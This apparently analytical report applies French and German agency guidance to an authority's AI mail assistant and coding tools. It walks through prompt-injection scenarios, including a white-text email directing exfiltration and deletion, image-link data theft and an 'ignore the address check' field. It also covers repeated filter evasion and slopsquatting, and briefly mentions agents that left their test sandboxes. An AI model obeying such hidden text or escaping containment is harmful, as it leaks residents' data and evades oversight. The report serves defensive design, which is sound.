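Google's Gemini leaked data after it processed a manipulated calendar entry, The Decoder reports, and a hidden instruction in an e-mail compromised ChatGPT's Deep Research function. Barcha Correia (2026) mentions hidden instructions in academic papers that told AI reviewers to give a positive verdict, and others in legal documents that were meant to influence proceedings. A resident who appeals against a decision by the authority could likewise hide an instruction in the appeal to make the assistant summarise a weak case favourably, without stealing any data.

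### What a filter means for staffing

Neither ANSSI's guide nor the accounts of BSI's paper give error rates for filters, so these figures are invented. Suppose the authority's 2,000 employees send 20,000 queries a day, 20 of them malicious, and a filter catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

The filter catches 19 attacks and misses one. It also flags about 200 of the 19,980 harmless queries, so staff receive about 219 alarms a day, of which only about 9% are real. The share is low because there are 999 harmless queries for every malicious one, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

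| Situation | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 19 | 1 | 200 | 9% |
| Filter catches 99% of attacks | 19.8 | 0.2 | 200 | 9% |
| Filter wrongly flags only 0.1% | 19 | 1 | 20 | 49% |
| Filter flags only 0.1% but catches only 80% | 16 | 4 | 20 | 44% |
| Only 2 malicious queries a day | 1.9 | 0.1 | 200 | 1% |

A better detection rate hardly changes the workload. Fewer false alarms reduce it considerably, but developers usually achieve this by making the filter less sensitive, which lets more attacks through. A supplier who advertises only a detection rate of 95% or 99% omits the false alarm rate, which determines how many people the customer must employ. The authority should ask for both rates and measure them again on its own queries, since official letters differ from suppliers' test texts.

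If an employee needs five minutes to examine each alarm, 219 alarms take more than 18 hours. That is full-time work for two or three people every day, and they spend almost an hour for each real attack they find. After a few weeks of mostly false alarms, they may stop looking closely.

The authority could let the filter block queries automatically and have staff examine every alarm that involves personnel files or the mail system, plus a small sample of the rest. At ten queries a day, the average employee would then have a harmless query blocked about once every ten working days. Most people would accept that if they could rephrase the question or ask a colleague to release it.

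Attackers can also rephrase and try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Blocking the account after three alarms, much as Alt and colleagues suggest, reduces this to about 14%. Blocking accounts does not help against hostile e-mail, because the attacker has no account and can use a new address each time.

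A filter that misses one attack per working day misses about 250 a year. A second filter would catch some of them, but probably fewer than its detection rate suggests, since wording that gets past one filter often gets past a similar one. The authority should therefore plan for some attacks to reach the model. The harm they do then depends mainly on what the assistant can read and do.

### What to record

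When an attack does get through, the logs have to show how. In recommendation R29, ANSSI lists six things to record:

- the user's query;
- the processing of the query before it goes to the model;
- calls to plugins;
- requests for additional data;
- what the output filters did;
- the answer that the user received.

The logs must include the text sent to the model as well as the user's query, because the system may reformat the query for security or performance and add documents to it. For example, an employee might ask the assistant to draft a reply to a resident's e-mail, and a hidden instruction in that e-mail might cause the draft to include another resident's address. An investigator who had only the employee's harmless query and the answer might conclude that the model had made a mistake. The full text would show the hidden instruction, and the requests for additional data would show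 where the address came from.

The second item is worded loosely enough that a developer could record that the system cleaned the query and added three passages without storing the resulting text. ANSSI explains that the aim is to reconstruct the whole event, so the log should contain the exact text. The authority should also record the versions of the model and of each document, although ANSSI does not list them. Otherwise, an investigator who repeats the query a month later may get a different answer because someone has updated the system.

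The volume of data is manageable. If each full text contains 10,000 characters, 20,000 queries a day produce about 200 megabytes, or 50 gigabytes in a year of 250 working days. Confidentiality is the harder problem, because an administrator who can read the logs can read extracts from personnel files even without access to the document store. The authority should encrypt the logs, restrict access to a few people and record each time someone opens them.

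ANSSI does not set a retention period for logs and leaves that to CNIL's rules. Deleting logs early protects employees and residents, but it also destroys evidence of attacks that go unnoticed for months. The authority could keep the full texts for a short time and less sensitive details, such as times, document numbers and filter alarms, for longer. If an investigation begins, the authority can preserve the relevant full texts.

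### Working without the assistant

In recommendation R15, ANSSI asks organisations to plan for the failure of the AI system. While designing the project, they should provide a reduced version of the service that works without AI. At a minimum, ANSSI recommends a procedure that lets users bypass the system. The fallback covers both breakdowns and cases where the system still runs but gives inconsistent answers.

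Having an alternative to the assistant also makes the security measures easier to enforce. If the input filter stops working, the authority has to choose between letting every query through unchecked and shutting the assistant down. Without an alternative, managers will be tempted to keep the assistant running. With an ordinary keyword search and a set of reply templates, the authority can switch it off and continue working.

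The fallback needs enough staff. Suppose employees answer 600 e-mails a day, and each e-mail takes four minutes with the assistant and 12 without it. A day without the assistant then requires an extra 80 hours of work, or about ten more full-time employees. The authority probably cannot find them at short notice, so it should decide in advance which e-mails can wait and which have legal deadlines. It should also name the person who may switch the assistant off, including at weekends. Employees who joined after the assistant was introduced may never have answered an e-mail without it and will need practice.

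### The Paris crisis exercise

On 11 February 2025, during the AI Action Summit, ANSSI and Campus Cyber ran a tabletop exercise to test how organisations might deal with such failures. In a tabletop exercise, people discuss an invented crisis without touching real systems. ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025) reports that more than 200 professionals of 20 nationalities took part, from technology companies, start-ups and industry, among others, with 50 facilitators and observers. ANSSI mixed AI specialists, security experts and crisis managers in each room because it thinks the AI and security communities do not cooperate enough.

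The facilitators revealed the story step by step and asked the groups what they would do. It had two parts:

- *An office assistant.* Opportunistic attackers exploited a critical flaw in an open-source model for office work, and data leaked through the assistant.
- *An airport.* A state-backed attacker poisoned video surveillance data to compromise a critical AI control system.

ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices*, an annex to the findings, reports that participants agreed an organisation should first disconnect the affected system from the internet but leave the machine switched on, because cutting the power can destroy evidence. They would start an investigation at the same time, follow a crisis checklist and notify the authorities where the law requires it. AI systems are harder to isolate than a single computer, since the model, its data and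 its interfaces may be in different places.

The discussions also showed what organisations lack in such a crisis:

- *A simple way to repair a model.* Software companies can usually send customers a patch. A change to an AI model can disrupt the fine-tuning that customers have done, and retraining is expensive. It can also be hard to find out which input triggers a flaw. Participants suggested stronger filters, a temporary replacement model or small adjustments to the parameters.
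- *Standard criteria for choosing a model.* Buyers have no common measures for a model's security or for how well anyone can explain its decisions.
- *Shared information.* Specialists in AI and in cybersecurity work too separately, and data scientists need security alerts that they can understand.
- *A clear way to tell an attack from a malfunction.* A wrong answer could result from either, and investigators need people from several disciplines to find out.

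The authority would also face the last problem. If filter alarms rose from 219 to 400 in a day, the cause could be an attack, a filter update or many questions about a new benefit. To tell which, the authority would need the full logs and someone who knows the normal pattern.

Participants proposed recording the model's reasoning step by step, which goes beyond R29. This could help investigators, but the record is best treated as a clue because the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. It can also contain sensitive data.

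The annex contradicts itself on whether existing crisis plans are good enough. Its answer to the seventh question first calls for a significant overhaul but ends by saying that organisations only need to add the particular features of AI to their current plans. ANSSI's main report supports the second position, stating that existing crisis arrangements fully apply to AI. Adding to the current plan is also more practical for the authority, whose staff already know their general plan.

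The exercise recorded what experts said they would do, so it cannot show how quickly they would detect a real attack or whether their fallback would work. ANSSI adds that the resulting recommendations do not bind the participants or the organisers. Other organisations can repeat the exercise with a free English kit containing the scenario, questions and facilitator instructions. The authority could use the office assistant scenario almost unchanged and, as part of the exercise, have its employees answer one morning's post without the assistant.

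## Limiting what the system can do on its own

If a hostile e-mail gets past the filters, an assistant that only shows text can mislead the employee reading it, but one that can send e-mails, change records or start programs can cause harm before anyone notices. Four of ANSSI's recommendations therefore restrict the actions an AI system may take automatically, its connections to other software and the network it runs in. The joint ANSSI-BSI zero-trust paper covers many of the same topics and was written with agents in mind.

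### ANSSI's limits on automatic actions

In recommendation R9, ANSSI advises organisations to configure an AI system so that it cannot carry out critical actions automatically. Its examples of critical business actions are bank transactions, publishing content and anything that physically affects people. For IT infrastructure, its examples are reconfiguring network components, creating users with special rights and deploying virtual machines. ANSSI also warns against letting an AI system explore the network and then install network settings or firewall rules by itself.

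ANSSI justifies R9 by pointing out that the models are unpredictable, which is a problem even without an attacker. Most LLMs can give different answers to the same query, and they sometimes hallucinate, producing false content that has no basis in real data. A person who reads an invented answer may notice the mistake, but a program that receives it as a command carries it out. ANSSI therefore wants a person to intervene, for instance by confirming on a screen, before the system makes any decision with a major effect on the business or on the protection of people and property.

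In Recommendation R27, ANSSI strongly advises limiting or even prohibiting automatic actions that an AI system triggers in response to uncontrolled inputs, such as e-mails or data from the internet. The concern is indirect prompt injection, for which ANSSI refers readers to *Not what you've signed up for*, a research article on attacks against real applications.

An organisation has to apply both recommendations to every action. At the regional authority, the result could look like this:

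| | Input the authority controls | Input from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Critical action | An employee asks the assistant to publish a notice on the website: a person confirms it (R9) | An e-mail asks for a resident's benefit to go to a new bank account: a person confirms it (R9 and R27) |
| Other action | An employee asks the assistant to save a summary in their own folder: it can do so automatically | An e-mail proposes a meeting and the assistant could enter it in a calendar: limit or prohibit this (R27) |

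The column headings are hard to apply because the authority's internal document store includes procurement files with bids from outside companies. A bidder could hide an instruction in a bid, and the assistant might retrieve it months later when an employee asks about a contract. The authority should therefore treat text according to who wrote it, even if it has been in the authority's own store for years.

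ANSSI gives examples of critical actions but does not define "critical", so the authority needs its own list. It could ask whether it can reverse an action, how many people the action affects and whether money or legal rights are at stake. ANSSI's examples do not include replies to residents, but a reply with the wrong deadline could cause someone to lose the right to appeal, which is a good reason to put replies on the list.

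### Connections and isolation

Many plugins come from the model's developer. They can link the system to office software and social networks, or to the systems that manage user accounts and network equipment. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the AI system can use the same links to move further into the organisation. In recommendation R26, ANSSI therefore asks organisations to document and approve every connection. They should also:

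- filter the traffic strictly at network level, encrypt it and authenticate it;
- use secure protocols with the central login service, such as OpenID Connect, which lets an application confirm a user's identity without handling the password;
- check whether each request is authorised, in addition to checking who makes it;
- log the interactions in enough detail.

The authorisation check is easy to leave out. Suppose the assistant asks the mail server to open a mailbox. The server first authenticates the request by confirming that it comes from the assistant. It must then authorise the request by deciding whether the assistant may open this mailbox for this employee. If the server stopped after authentication, every request from the assistant would succeed, including one caused by an attacker's e-mail.

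The authority's assistant needs connections to the document store, the mail system, the staff directory and the logging server. The firewall can block everything else, including the open internet. Without this block, confidential text could leak even if the assistant sends no e-mail. A hidden instruction could make the model put an image in its answer and add the text to the image's web address. When the software tries to load the image, it sends the text to the attacker's server. The authority has to apply the same block to the program in which employees read the answers, since that program might load the image itself.

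Recommendation R12 separates training, deployment and production, while R28 isolates the AI system from the organisation's other applications by giving it its own network zones. An attacker who took over the assistant's server would then not be in the same network zone as the payroll system. ANSSI ties this measure to how the system is used and how important it is to the business.

Isolation does not control what passes through the approved connections. An assistant in a separate zone can still delete a resident's e-mails if the mail system allows this, so the authority must also limit the assistant's rights in each application it connects to.

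### The joint zero-trust paper

*Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust: Foundation for Secure Agentic Systems*, the joint paper of August 2025, applies continuous identity and authorisation checks to LLM systems.

Because indirect prompt injection can damage confidentiality, integrity and availability, ANSSI and BSI warn against blindly trusting the outputs or automated actions of an LLM system that an attacker may have compromised, according to Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025). Privacy Daily mistakenly names CNIL, not ANSSI, as the French author.

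The paper is for system architects, operators and public authorities in both countries. It concentrates on the application around the model and covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. ANSSI and BSI do not prescribe particular technologies, and their six principles are not mandatory. An organisation therefore has to turn each principle into measures of its own. The regional authority could do so as follows:

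- *Authentication and authorisation.* The danger is that the assistant has more rights than the employee it is working for. The document store should check the employee's rights at every search, even when the request comes from another part of the same system.
- *Input and output restrictions.* Outside text can carry instructions in, and answers can carry data or harmful links out. Besides marking outside passages as untrusted, the authority could remove any web address that does not belong to an approved site.
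- *Sandboxing.* A sandbox is a closed environment in which software can run without reaching anything outside it. Without one, a manipulated task can affect the tasks that follow. The authority could start a new session for each e-mail and delete the working memory afterwards, so that an instruction hidden in Monday's post cannot influence Tuesday's replies.
- *Monitoring, reporting and controlling.* An attack can continue for weeks if nobody is watching. If the assistant normally opens five documents for a draft and suddenly opens 500, the software should stop the task and alert a named person.
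- *Threat intelligence.* This means collecting information about current attacks. Filters and tests become outdated without it. One employee could follow the warnings from BSI and from ANSSI's incident-response team and add each new trick to the authority's test e-mails.
- *Awareness.* Employees may trust a well-written draft or fail to recognise an attack. The authority could show them manipulated drafts during training, including some that look harmless.

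In its summary of the paper, ANSSI emphasises limited access rights, transparent decision-making and human supervision of critical decisions. Transparency is the hardest of these to achieve with an LLM. The authority can record which documents and plugins the assistant used, which is usually enough to find the source of a wrong sentence, but it cannot fully reconstruct why the model chose one wording over another.

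The two agencies say that "residual risks may remain" in LLM applications even if an organisation follows every zero trust principle, Privacy Daily reports.

Zero trust reduces the number of things an assistant can do, but it cannot separate good requests from bad ones among those that remain. An assistant that follows an attacker's instruction still has a genuine identity and valid rights. When it asks the mail system to open a message, every check succeeds, whether the request began with the employee's question or with hidden text in an e-mail. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider gets a program to use its legitimate rights for the wrong purpose.

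Linux Pro Magazine's *Security for LLM Agents* quotes the American security specialist Bruce Schneier as saying, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." His claim covers every system that may encounter untrusted data. The failure rates that ctsd reported for Astra and Opus 5 are lower than his claim might suggest, but far too high for a system that handles hundreds of outside e-mails a day without supervision.

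### One hostile e-mail and four designs

Suppose someone e-mails the authority a question about a parking permit. Below the question, the sender has added instructions in white text on a white background for the assistant to find the latest disciplinary decision, send it to another address and then delete the message. The employee would see only the question, but the model would receive all the text.

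In the worst design, which has no controls, the assistant processes incoming post automatically and uses its own account, which can open all 400,000 documents and send and delete e-mails. In less than a minute, the model reads the instruction, searches the store, receives the decision as part of its next prompt, sends it out and deletes the evidence from the mailbox. Nobody at the authority has done anything wrong, and the authority may never discover the leak unless its logs are complete.

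**Filters only.** The authority now adds a filter that checks the complete text and catches 95% of hidden instructions. It also uses a model that follows 8.5% of the hidden instructions it receives, the rate reported for Astra. The chance that a single e-mail succeeds falls to about 0.4%. However, the attacker can send 200 versions over a month, ten each working day from different addresses, which would hardly stand out among 600 e-mails a day. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 57%. A second filter on outgoing messages would probably not recognise a disciplinary decision after the model has summarised it, and the attacker can also ask for a translation.

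Under **least privilege**, the assistant searches with the rights of the employee who handles the e-mail. It can save drafts but cannot send or delete anything. The parking clerk cannot open personnel files, so the search returns none, and the instruction to delete the message also fails. Hussain notes that BSI includes the same idea, minimal action privileges, in its suggested baseline against evasion attacks.

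Some risk remains because the clerk can open other residents' permit applications. The attacker could ask for those instead, and the assistant could put the details into its draft reply. If the clerk sends the reply, the attacker receives them. An attacker could also write to the personnel department as a job applicant. The assistant would then have the access rights of one of the 30 officers who can read all 12,000 personnel files.

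The authority can narrow the assistant's rights further by basing them on the task as well as the employee. To answer a question about a permit, the assistant needs the public rules and the file of the resident who wrote. Ordinary software should select that file and take the reply address from the authority's records, since an attacker can write in another resident's name. The hidden instruction might still reach the model, but the model would not have access to anyone else's data.

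As a last step, an employee reads and approves the draft before it is sent. A paragraph about a stranger's disciplinary decision would be obvious in a letter about parking. But the hidden text could instead tell the assistant to confirm that the authority has waived the permit fee, which is a normal thing for such a letter to include. The employee would notice the false waiver only by checking the resident's file. Without that check, the attacker would have a written promise from the authority.

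To make this easier, the approval screen should show the recipient, the complete text, the full address of every link and the document behind each factual statement. If a sentence about a fee waiver has no source, the employee has a reason to look more closely. The screen should also show the original e-mail as plain text, which would make the white letters visible.

Approval works best after the other measures have removed the worst outcomes. Watching only for wrong statements about one resident's permit is much easier for an employee than watching for stolen files, deleted e-mails and false promises at the same time.

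### When people stop checking

Human approval loses its value when people approve too much. This problem, approval fatigue, gets worse as attacks become rarer. Suppose employees handle 600 drafts a day and one hostile draft reaches them each week, or one in 3,000. An employee who reads 60 drafts a day will see a hostile one about every ten weeks. In the other weeks, clicking "send" without reading would have been faster and caused no visible harm from attackers.

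Careful checking also reduces the 80 hours a day that the assistant is meant to save. If employees spend another five minutes on each e-mail opening the sources and comparing them with the draft, the saving falls to 30 hours, and if they spend eight minutes, it falls to zero.

Companies that use agents report a similar problem. In a survey by the American data security company Rubrik, 81% of companies said that supervising agents took more time than the agents saved. While 80% of managers believed they had a good view of their agents, 86% expected that within a year agents would spread beyond what their security systems could handle. These percentages are weak evidence because Rubrik sells security products and benefits from such worries. The survey also does not show how often tired reviewers approve something harmful.

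ANSSI's 2024 guide does not discuss approval fatigue, but its recommendations address the problem mainly by limiting when approval is necessary. R9 requires approval only for critical actions, and R27 lets an organisation prohibit an action altogether, so that nobody has to approve it. BSI is more sceptical about the reviewer. Its two countermeasures against automation bias, explainability and informing users, may improve each check but do not reduce the number of checks.

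The authority could combine the two approaches in several ways:

- *Use fixed texts for routine replies.* The model chooses one of 20 approved letters and cannot change the wording. A hidden instruction could at worst cause the wrong letter to go out. This fits the "limit" option in R27, and employees no longer need to read confirmations of receipt.
- *Match the check to the consequences.* A letter about opening hours needs a glance. A letter that grants money or sets a deadline needs a comparison with the file, and a second employee could confirm large sums.
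- *Include test drafts.* If one draft in 100 contains a planted error, an employee with 60 drafts a day sees one roughly every two days. The software must prevent these drafts from leaving the building. The authority then learns what share of errors its reviewers catch, a figure it otherwise would not have.
- *Limit the number of approvals per person.* If the detection rate falls after the 40th draft, the authority should give the rest to someone else.

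Test drafts could make employees feel watched, so the authority should use the results to improve the screen and the workload, not to rate individuals. Staff representatives will probably want this in writing.

### Agents

In its podcast, BSI compares today's everyday AI models to an assistant on call who answers a question and is then done. An agent works towards a goal in several steps, each building on the result of the last, so an instruction hidden in a single web page can influence everything the agent does afterwards. The Decoder reported in its article on BSI's November 2025 paper that agentic systems are especially at risk from evasion attacks. Isolation can also fail. In several incidents in 2026, agents left the test environments meant to contain them.

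ANSSI did not write its 2024 guide for agents, and R27 is the hardest recommendation to reconcile with how they work. An agent that searches the web or reads e-mail handles uncontrolled input at almost every step, so a strict reading of R27 would prohibit most of what makes the agent useful.

Neither agency had published detailed guidance specifically on securing agents by mid-2026, though the joint zero-trust paper came closest. In June 2026, ANSSI's list of AI publications included no separate text on agents, and the short one that followed in October gives only condensed advice. French readers can find more detail in Hub France IA's *Analyse des attaques sur les systèmes de l'IA* (2026), a white paper written with Campus Cyber that has a chapter on agentic systems, but it is not an ANSSI text.

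BSI said in February 2026 that it was working on security criteria and best practices for agents, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Aufregung um OpenClaw*, but it does not appear to have published the finished criteria. Its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for a personal AI assistant that people can control through messengers such as WhatsApp, gives an idea of its position. BSI recommended the software only for IT professionals who know how to configure and secure servers, and suggested running it on a separate system or in a sandbox. A wrong setting could let outsiders take over the server. BSI also criticised the open exchange of "skills", add-ons through which the assistant interacts with its surroundings, because more and more of them contained malware.

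The advice on OpenClaw is stricter about who may use an agent than about what the agent may do. A sandbox protects the rest of the computer, but a user who gives the assistant a mailbox password lets it act outside the sandbox. BSI's general advice on limiting privileges therefore still applies. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that American, British and other agencies ideally want agents used only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

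Suppose the authority later wants an agent to process 200 applications for parking permits a day. The agent would read each application, look up the vehicle and the address in two registers, calculate the fee and issue the permit. If employees had to approve each of these five steps, they would make 1,000 approvals a day and tire quickly. If nobody approved anything, an applicant who wrote "ignore the address check" in the comments field might receive a permit.

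The authority can avoid both by limiting the model to reading the free text and filling in three fields: name, address and number plate. Ordinary software accepts a number plate only in the correct format, which leaves no room for an instruction, and compares all three fields with the registers. If everything matches, the software calculates the fee and issues the permit. Applications that do not match go to an employee. If that happens with 30 of the 200 and each takes three minutes, the employee needs an hour and a half a day.

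The system still acts on outside input, so R27 applies, but the authority has limited it to issuing revocable permits for people and vehicles confirmed in the authority's own registers. The authority could also cap permits at 250 a day. If an unforeseen fault or attack pushed the number to the cap, the software would stop issuing permits until an employee found out why.

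## Writing software with AI assistants

The permit system in the last example is mostly ordinary code, and the authority's developers would probably write some of it with an AI coding assistant. Simple assistants suggest code as a developer types. More capable ones are agents that write whole programs, run commands and change files themselves. Unlike an error in a letter, which affects one resident, an error in the code affects every application until someone finds it. ANSSI covers generated code in recommendations R30 to R32 and published a separate paper with BSI on coding assistants.

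### ANSSI's recommendations on generated code

In recommendation R30, ANSSI asks organisations to check generated code systematically. They should:

- forbid the automatic execution of generated code in the development environment;
- forbid automatic commits, which save a change in the shared code store (the repository);
- add a tool to the development environment that helps to find and repair flaws in generated code;
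- check that the libraries the code refers to are harmless;
- have a person regularly assess the code that the assistant writes in reply to demanding standard queries.

The last measure tests the assistant, whereas the others protect a particular program. The authority could give the assistant the same ten tasks, such as writing a login page, after every update. If a new version wrote a login page that no longer limited login attempts, the developers would notice before the fault spread to several applications.

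In recommendation R31, ANSSI strongly advises against using generative AI to write blocks of code for critical modules, which handle cryptography (including logins, encryption and signatures), manage the access rights of users and administrators, or process sensitive data. A block is a complete set of instructions, such as a whole function or script, so a developer may still let the assistant finish a line in these modules. ANSSI called the recommendation "Limit" and did not word it as an absolute ban.

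Recommendation R32 calls for campaigns that teach developers about the risks, using public reports or research that demonstrates flaws in generated code. Developers can also learn to write better queries. ANSSI gives the example of asking for code, running static analysis on it (automated checks that do not run the program), and then asking the assistant to fix the flaws.

### The joint paper on coding assistants

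ANSSI and BSI published *AI Coding Assistants* on 4 October 2024, five months after the French guide. The agencies see uses for assistants at many stages of development, including writing common building blocks, looking for errors, proposing tests, explaining unfamiliar code to new employees and writing documentation. Assistants may eventually translate programs from old languages such as Cobol, which fewer and fewer people know, but the models of 2024 made too many mistakes. The agencies considered the evidence on productivity inconclusive. Developers reported less tiring work, but one study found no significant time savings.

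The first risk is the loss of confidential information, since code can contain passwords, keys and details of the organisation's network. ANSSI's threat centre gives two examples from general chatbots. Samsung employees disclosed sensitive information about semiconductor technology through ChatGPT in 2023, and criminals stole the login details of more than 100,000 ChatGPT accounts in 2022 and 2023 and resold them. Buyers may be able to read the accounts' saved conversations.

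The second risk is automation bias. Assistants present bad code in the same confident tone as good code, and beginners are the least able to tell the difference. The agencies add that programmers who rely on assistants may lose the ability to review code, and that programmers should be able to keep working without AI after an incident.

The third is poor code. The agencies cite a New York University study in which about 40% of the programs an assistant generated had security flaws. One cause is old code in the training data. For example, assistants still suggested protecting passwords with MD5 or a single round of SHA-256, which are so fast that a thief with a stolen password database can test enormous numbers of guesses. The studies date from 2022 to 2024 and examined older models, so the 40% figure cannot be used as an estimate for current assistants. The agencies also give no comparable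 figure for human programmers.

Attackers can also exploit the assistant by hiding instructions in a software package's documentation, which the assistant reads and may follow, or by publishing insecure code in the hope that model developers will train on it. Extensions that let an assistant act on e-mail, logs or release tools increase the potential damage. In 2026 ANSSI's threat centre also cited flaws in components that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data.

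The agencies address their recommendations to three groups:

- *Management* should analyse the risks before introducing a tool, paying particular attention to passwords and keys. It should offer developers an approved assistant, for example an open-source model on the organisation's own computers, so that they have no reason to use private accounts. It should also begin with a trial period and measure, for instance, how much new code appears and how the security team's workload changes.
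- *Developers* should know the limits of the tools, protect sensitive information and check all generated code. The paper says that they should check and "reproduce" it, which could suggest typing it again. Elsewhere the agencies write that developers should review and understand the code, which is almost certainly the meaning.
- *Researchers* should improve the security of training data, build datasets for translating old programming languages, develop automatic checks of code and carry out an independent study of productivity.

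The most expensive advice to follow concerns staff. If assistants help developers write more code, the teams that check it need similar productivity gains or more people. Suppose the authority's four developers each write 1,000 lines a week and a reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, so review takes 20 hours a week. If assistants double the output, review takes 40 hours, which is a full-time job for one employee. An authority that counts only the developers' saved time will overestimate the benefit.

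### Where the joint paper is softer and where it is stricter

| Subject | ANSSI's guide | Joint paper |
|---|---|---|
| Critical modules | Strongly advises against generated blocks | No restriction by type of module |
| Running generated code | Forbids automatic execution | Suggests function tests and a sandboxed development environment |
| Committing generated code | Forbids automatic commits | Asks developers to check the code first |
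| Keys and passwords in queries | Never in outside services (R34) | Keep them out of ordinary chatbots "if possible" |
| Private accounts | No specific rule | Prohibit them for business software |
| Size of the review team | Not discussed | Must keep pace with developers' output |
| Labelling generated code | Not discussed | Suggested, partly to help outside auditors |

The joint paper is less strict than ANSSI's guide about what the assistant may write, but stricter about how the organisation manages its use. It refers readers to ANSSI's guide for the general risks of LLMs and does not withdraw R31, so a French organisation should still regard R31 as ANSSI's position. A German organisation that reads only the joint paper will find no warning about critical modules as a category.

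### Packages that models invent

Developers usually build programs partly from packages of finished code, which they download by name from public registries. An assistant can suggest a package that does not exist, because the name resembles others in its training data. ANSSI and BSI cite an experiment in which 16 models wrote 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Of the 2.23 million packages the code imported, 19.7% did not exist. The share varied greatly between models and settings.

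An invented name is harmless until someone registers it. Attackers do so in a practice called slopsquatting, which ANSSI's threat centre described in February 2026. An attack could proceed as follows:

1. The attacker asks popular models typical programming questions and collects the names of packages that do not exist.
2. The attacker registers one of these names and uploads a malicious package.
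3. A developer at the authority asks for a way to read scanned parking permits, and the assistant suggests the same name.
4. The download now works, and the package can run the attacker's code with the developer's access rights.

Before the second step, the developer would have received an error message, but afterwards the package exists, so checking for it gives false reassurance. The threat centre writes that attackers already use this method, but names no victim and gives no number of cases.

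ANSSI and BSI advise developers to check an unknown package's age, number of users and repository activity. These checks catch a package created last week, but a patient attacker can register a name a year in advance. A list of permitted packages is safer because it blocks unknown names automatically, though someone has to review each new request. A software bill of materials (SBOM) helps only afterwards, when the authority needs to find which programs contain a package that turned out to be malicious.

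When an agent installs packages itself, no person has the chance to question an odd package name. For such tools, the authority should enforce the list in the software that downloads packages, because an instruction to the agent would be easier to bypass.

### BSI's guideline on secure software development

BSI also covers AI tools in Technical Guideline TR-03185, "Secure Software Lifecycle", which it wrote for manufacturers and based on IT-Grundschutz. Version 1.1.1 is dated 2 July 2026, according to a Provimedia press release on the German website Mittelstand Cafe, and appeared in BSI's list of changes on 21 August. Provimedia has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a package of checks for coding assistants, but its account is more credible because it plays down how much the guideline demands of users of these tools.

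The new section 0.1, "Utilising Artificial Intelligence", covers coding assistants, vulnerability scanners, LLMs and other AI tools, all of which the guideline treats as "resources and tools used". BSI writes that developers "shall" consider the additional risks it sees in these tools, for instance because they work with probabilities. It also strongly recommends using AI tools, above all AI-based vulnerability scanners for testing software, because their abilities are growing rapidly.

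Neither statement is a numbered requirement. The guideline defines MUST, SHOULD and MAY in capital letters, and section 0.1 does not use them. A manufacturer could therefore decline to use an AI scanner without failing a requirement. The general requirements still apply to generated code. Provimedia picked out five that matter most, and the regional authority could apply them as follows:

| Requirement in TR-03185 | At the authority |
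|---|---|
| Decide what a new tool is for and what information it will process (MUST) | List the code and data that the assistant may read |
| Check source code for errors; use static analysis (SHOULD) | Have a second developer read generated code after the automatic scan |
| Take outside components only from trustworthy sources (MUST) | Allow only packages on the approved list |
| Let different people develop and test (SHOULD) | The person who instructed the assistant does not test the result |
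| Document each release (MUST) | Record who approved a change that an agent wrote |

The guideline counts anyone responsible for producing software as a manufacturer, whatever the form of organisation, so the authority's own development team would qualify. The guideline is not law, and a certificate currently provides little information about AI. BSI certifies only the part on proprietary software, using the German text of August 2024. Certification of development processes, which began with a pilot for health apps in February 2026, lasts three years and requires annual audits, according to VATupdate's *BSI introduces process certification for faster ongoing compliance of secure software updates* (2026).

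Germany's AI security institute, which BSI and the Federal Network Agency are setting up, called the passage a first step, Mittelstand Cafe reports. The requirements could become more specific once a state of the art exists. The institute does not want developers to use the most powerful models widely for scanning, because access is limited, the cost is high and nobody has evaluated the risks sufficiently. BSI's strong recommendation is therefore, in effect, to use moderately powerful AI scanners. These can still save time against attackers. BSI expects AI to shorten the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*.

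### Can organisations still keep generated code out of critical modules?

ANSSI wrote R31 in April 2024. By that October, ANSSI and BSI described coding assistants as already widespread in many organisations and expected them to become an integral part of software development. In a later report on AI for coding, eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs large databases for border control and justice, writes that generative AI has spread like no technology before it. Neither statement includes a measure of the share of new code that comes from assistants. IT Security Guru (2026) reported that AI was the strongest influence on software security programmes in a study of 111 organisations by the security company Black Duck.

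Recent security evidence gives limited support to ANSSI's choice of modules. The security company Armis had an AI tool build an application and found 18 of the 25 most critical types of software weakness in it, according to Euro Security's *AI-generated code*. They included faulty cryptography, insufficient authentication and insufficient access control, all areas R31 covers. But this was a single application, tested by a company that sells security products, so it cannot show how often such faults occur.

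Mittelstand Cafe's *Top 10 für LLM-Anwendungen 2026* reports that OWASP, an open community of software security specialists, considers it known and documented that generated code often contains more vulnerabilities than human code. OWASP's 2026 list of LLM risks includes insecure assistant code under improper handling of model output. That entry fell from fifth to tenth place, but this does not show that the code has become safer, because the ranking only compares risks with each other and three quarters of it comes from a vote among experts.

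How easily an organisation can follow R31 depends on the type of module. Cryptography is the easiest, because few organisations should write their own, and the authority's developers can themselves write the few lines needed to call an established library. However, R31 covers blocks of code, and the instruction to protect passwords with MD5 may take up only one line. The authority should therefore check which method the code uses, whoever wrote it.

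Access rights are also manageable, because the code that decides which employee may open which file is short, rarely changes and can be kept in a separate repository that no assistant may write to.

The third category, sensitive data, is difficult because R31 does not define it, and R34 counts contact details as sensitive. Suppose the permit system has 60 modules, of which two handle cryptography, four handle access rights and 44 process names, addresses or number plates. Read literally, R31 would keep generated blocks out of 50 modules. Few development teams would accept this for long, and some developers would probably paste in generated functions without telling anyone. If the list included only cryptography and access rights, the authority would protect six modules and could enforce the rule.

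The other 44 need a different protection. Developers could route all requests for personal data through one small handwritten module that checks the user's rights and records each request. Generated code would receive only the fields it needs. A generated function that prints letters could still contain an error, but it could not read the whole register of residents.

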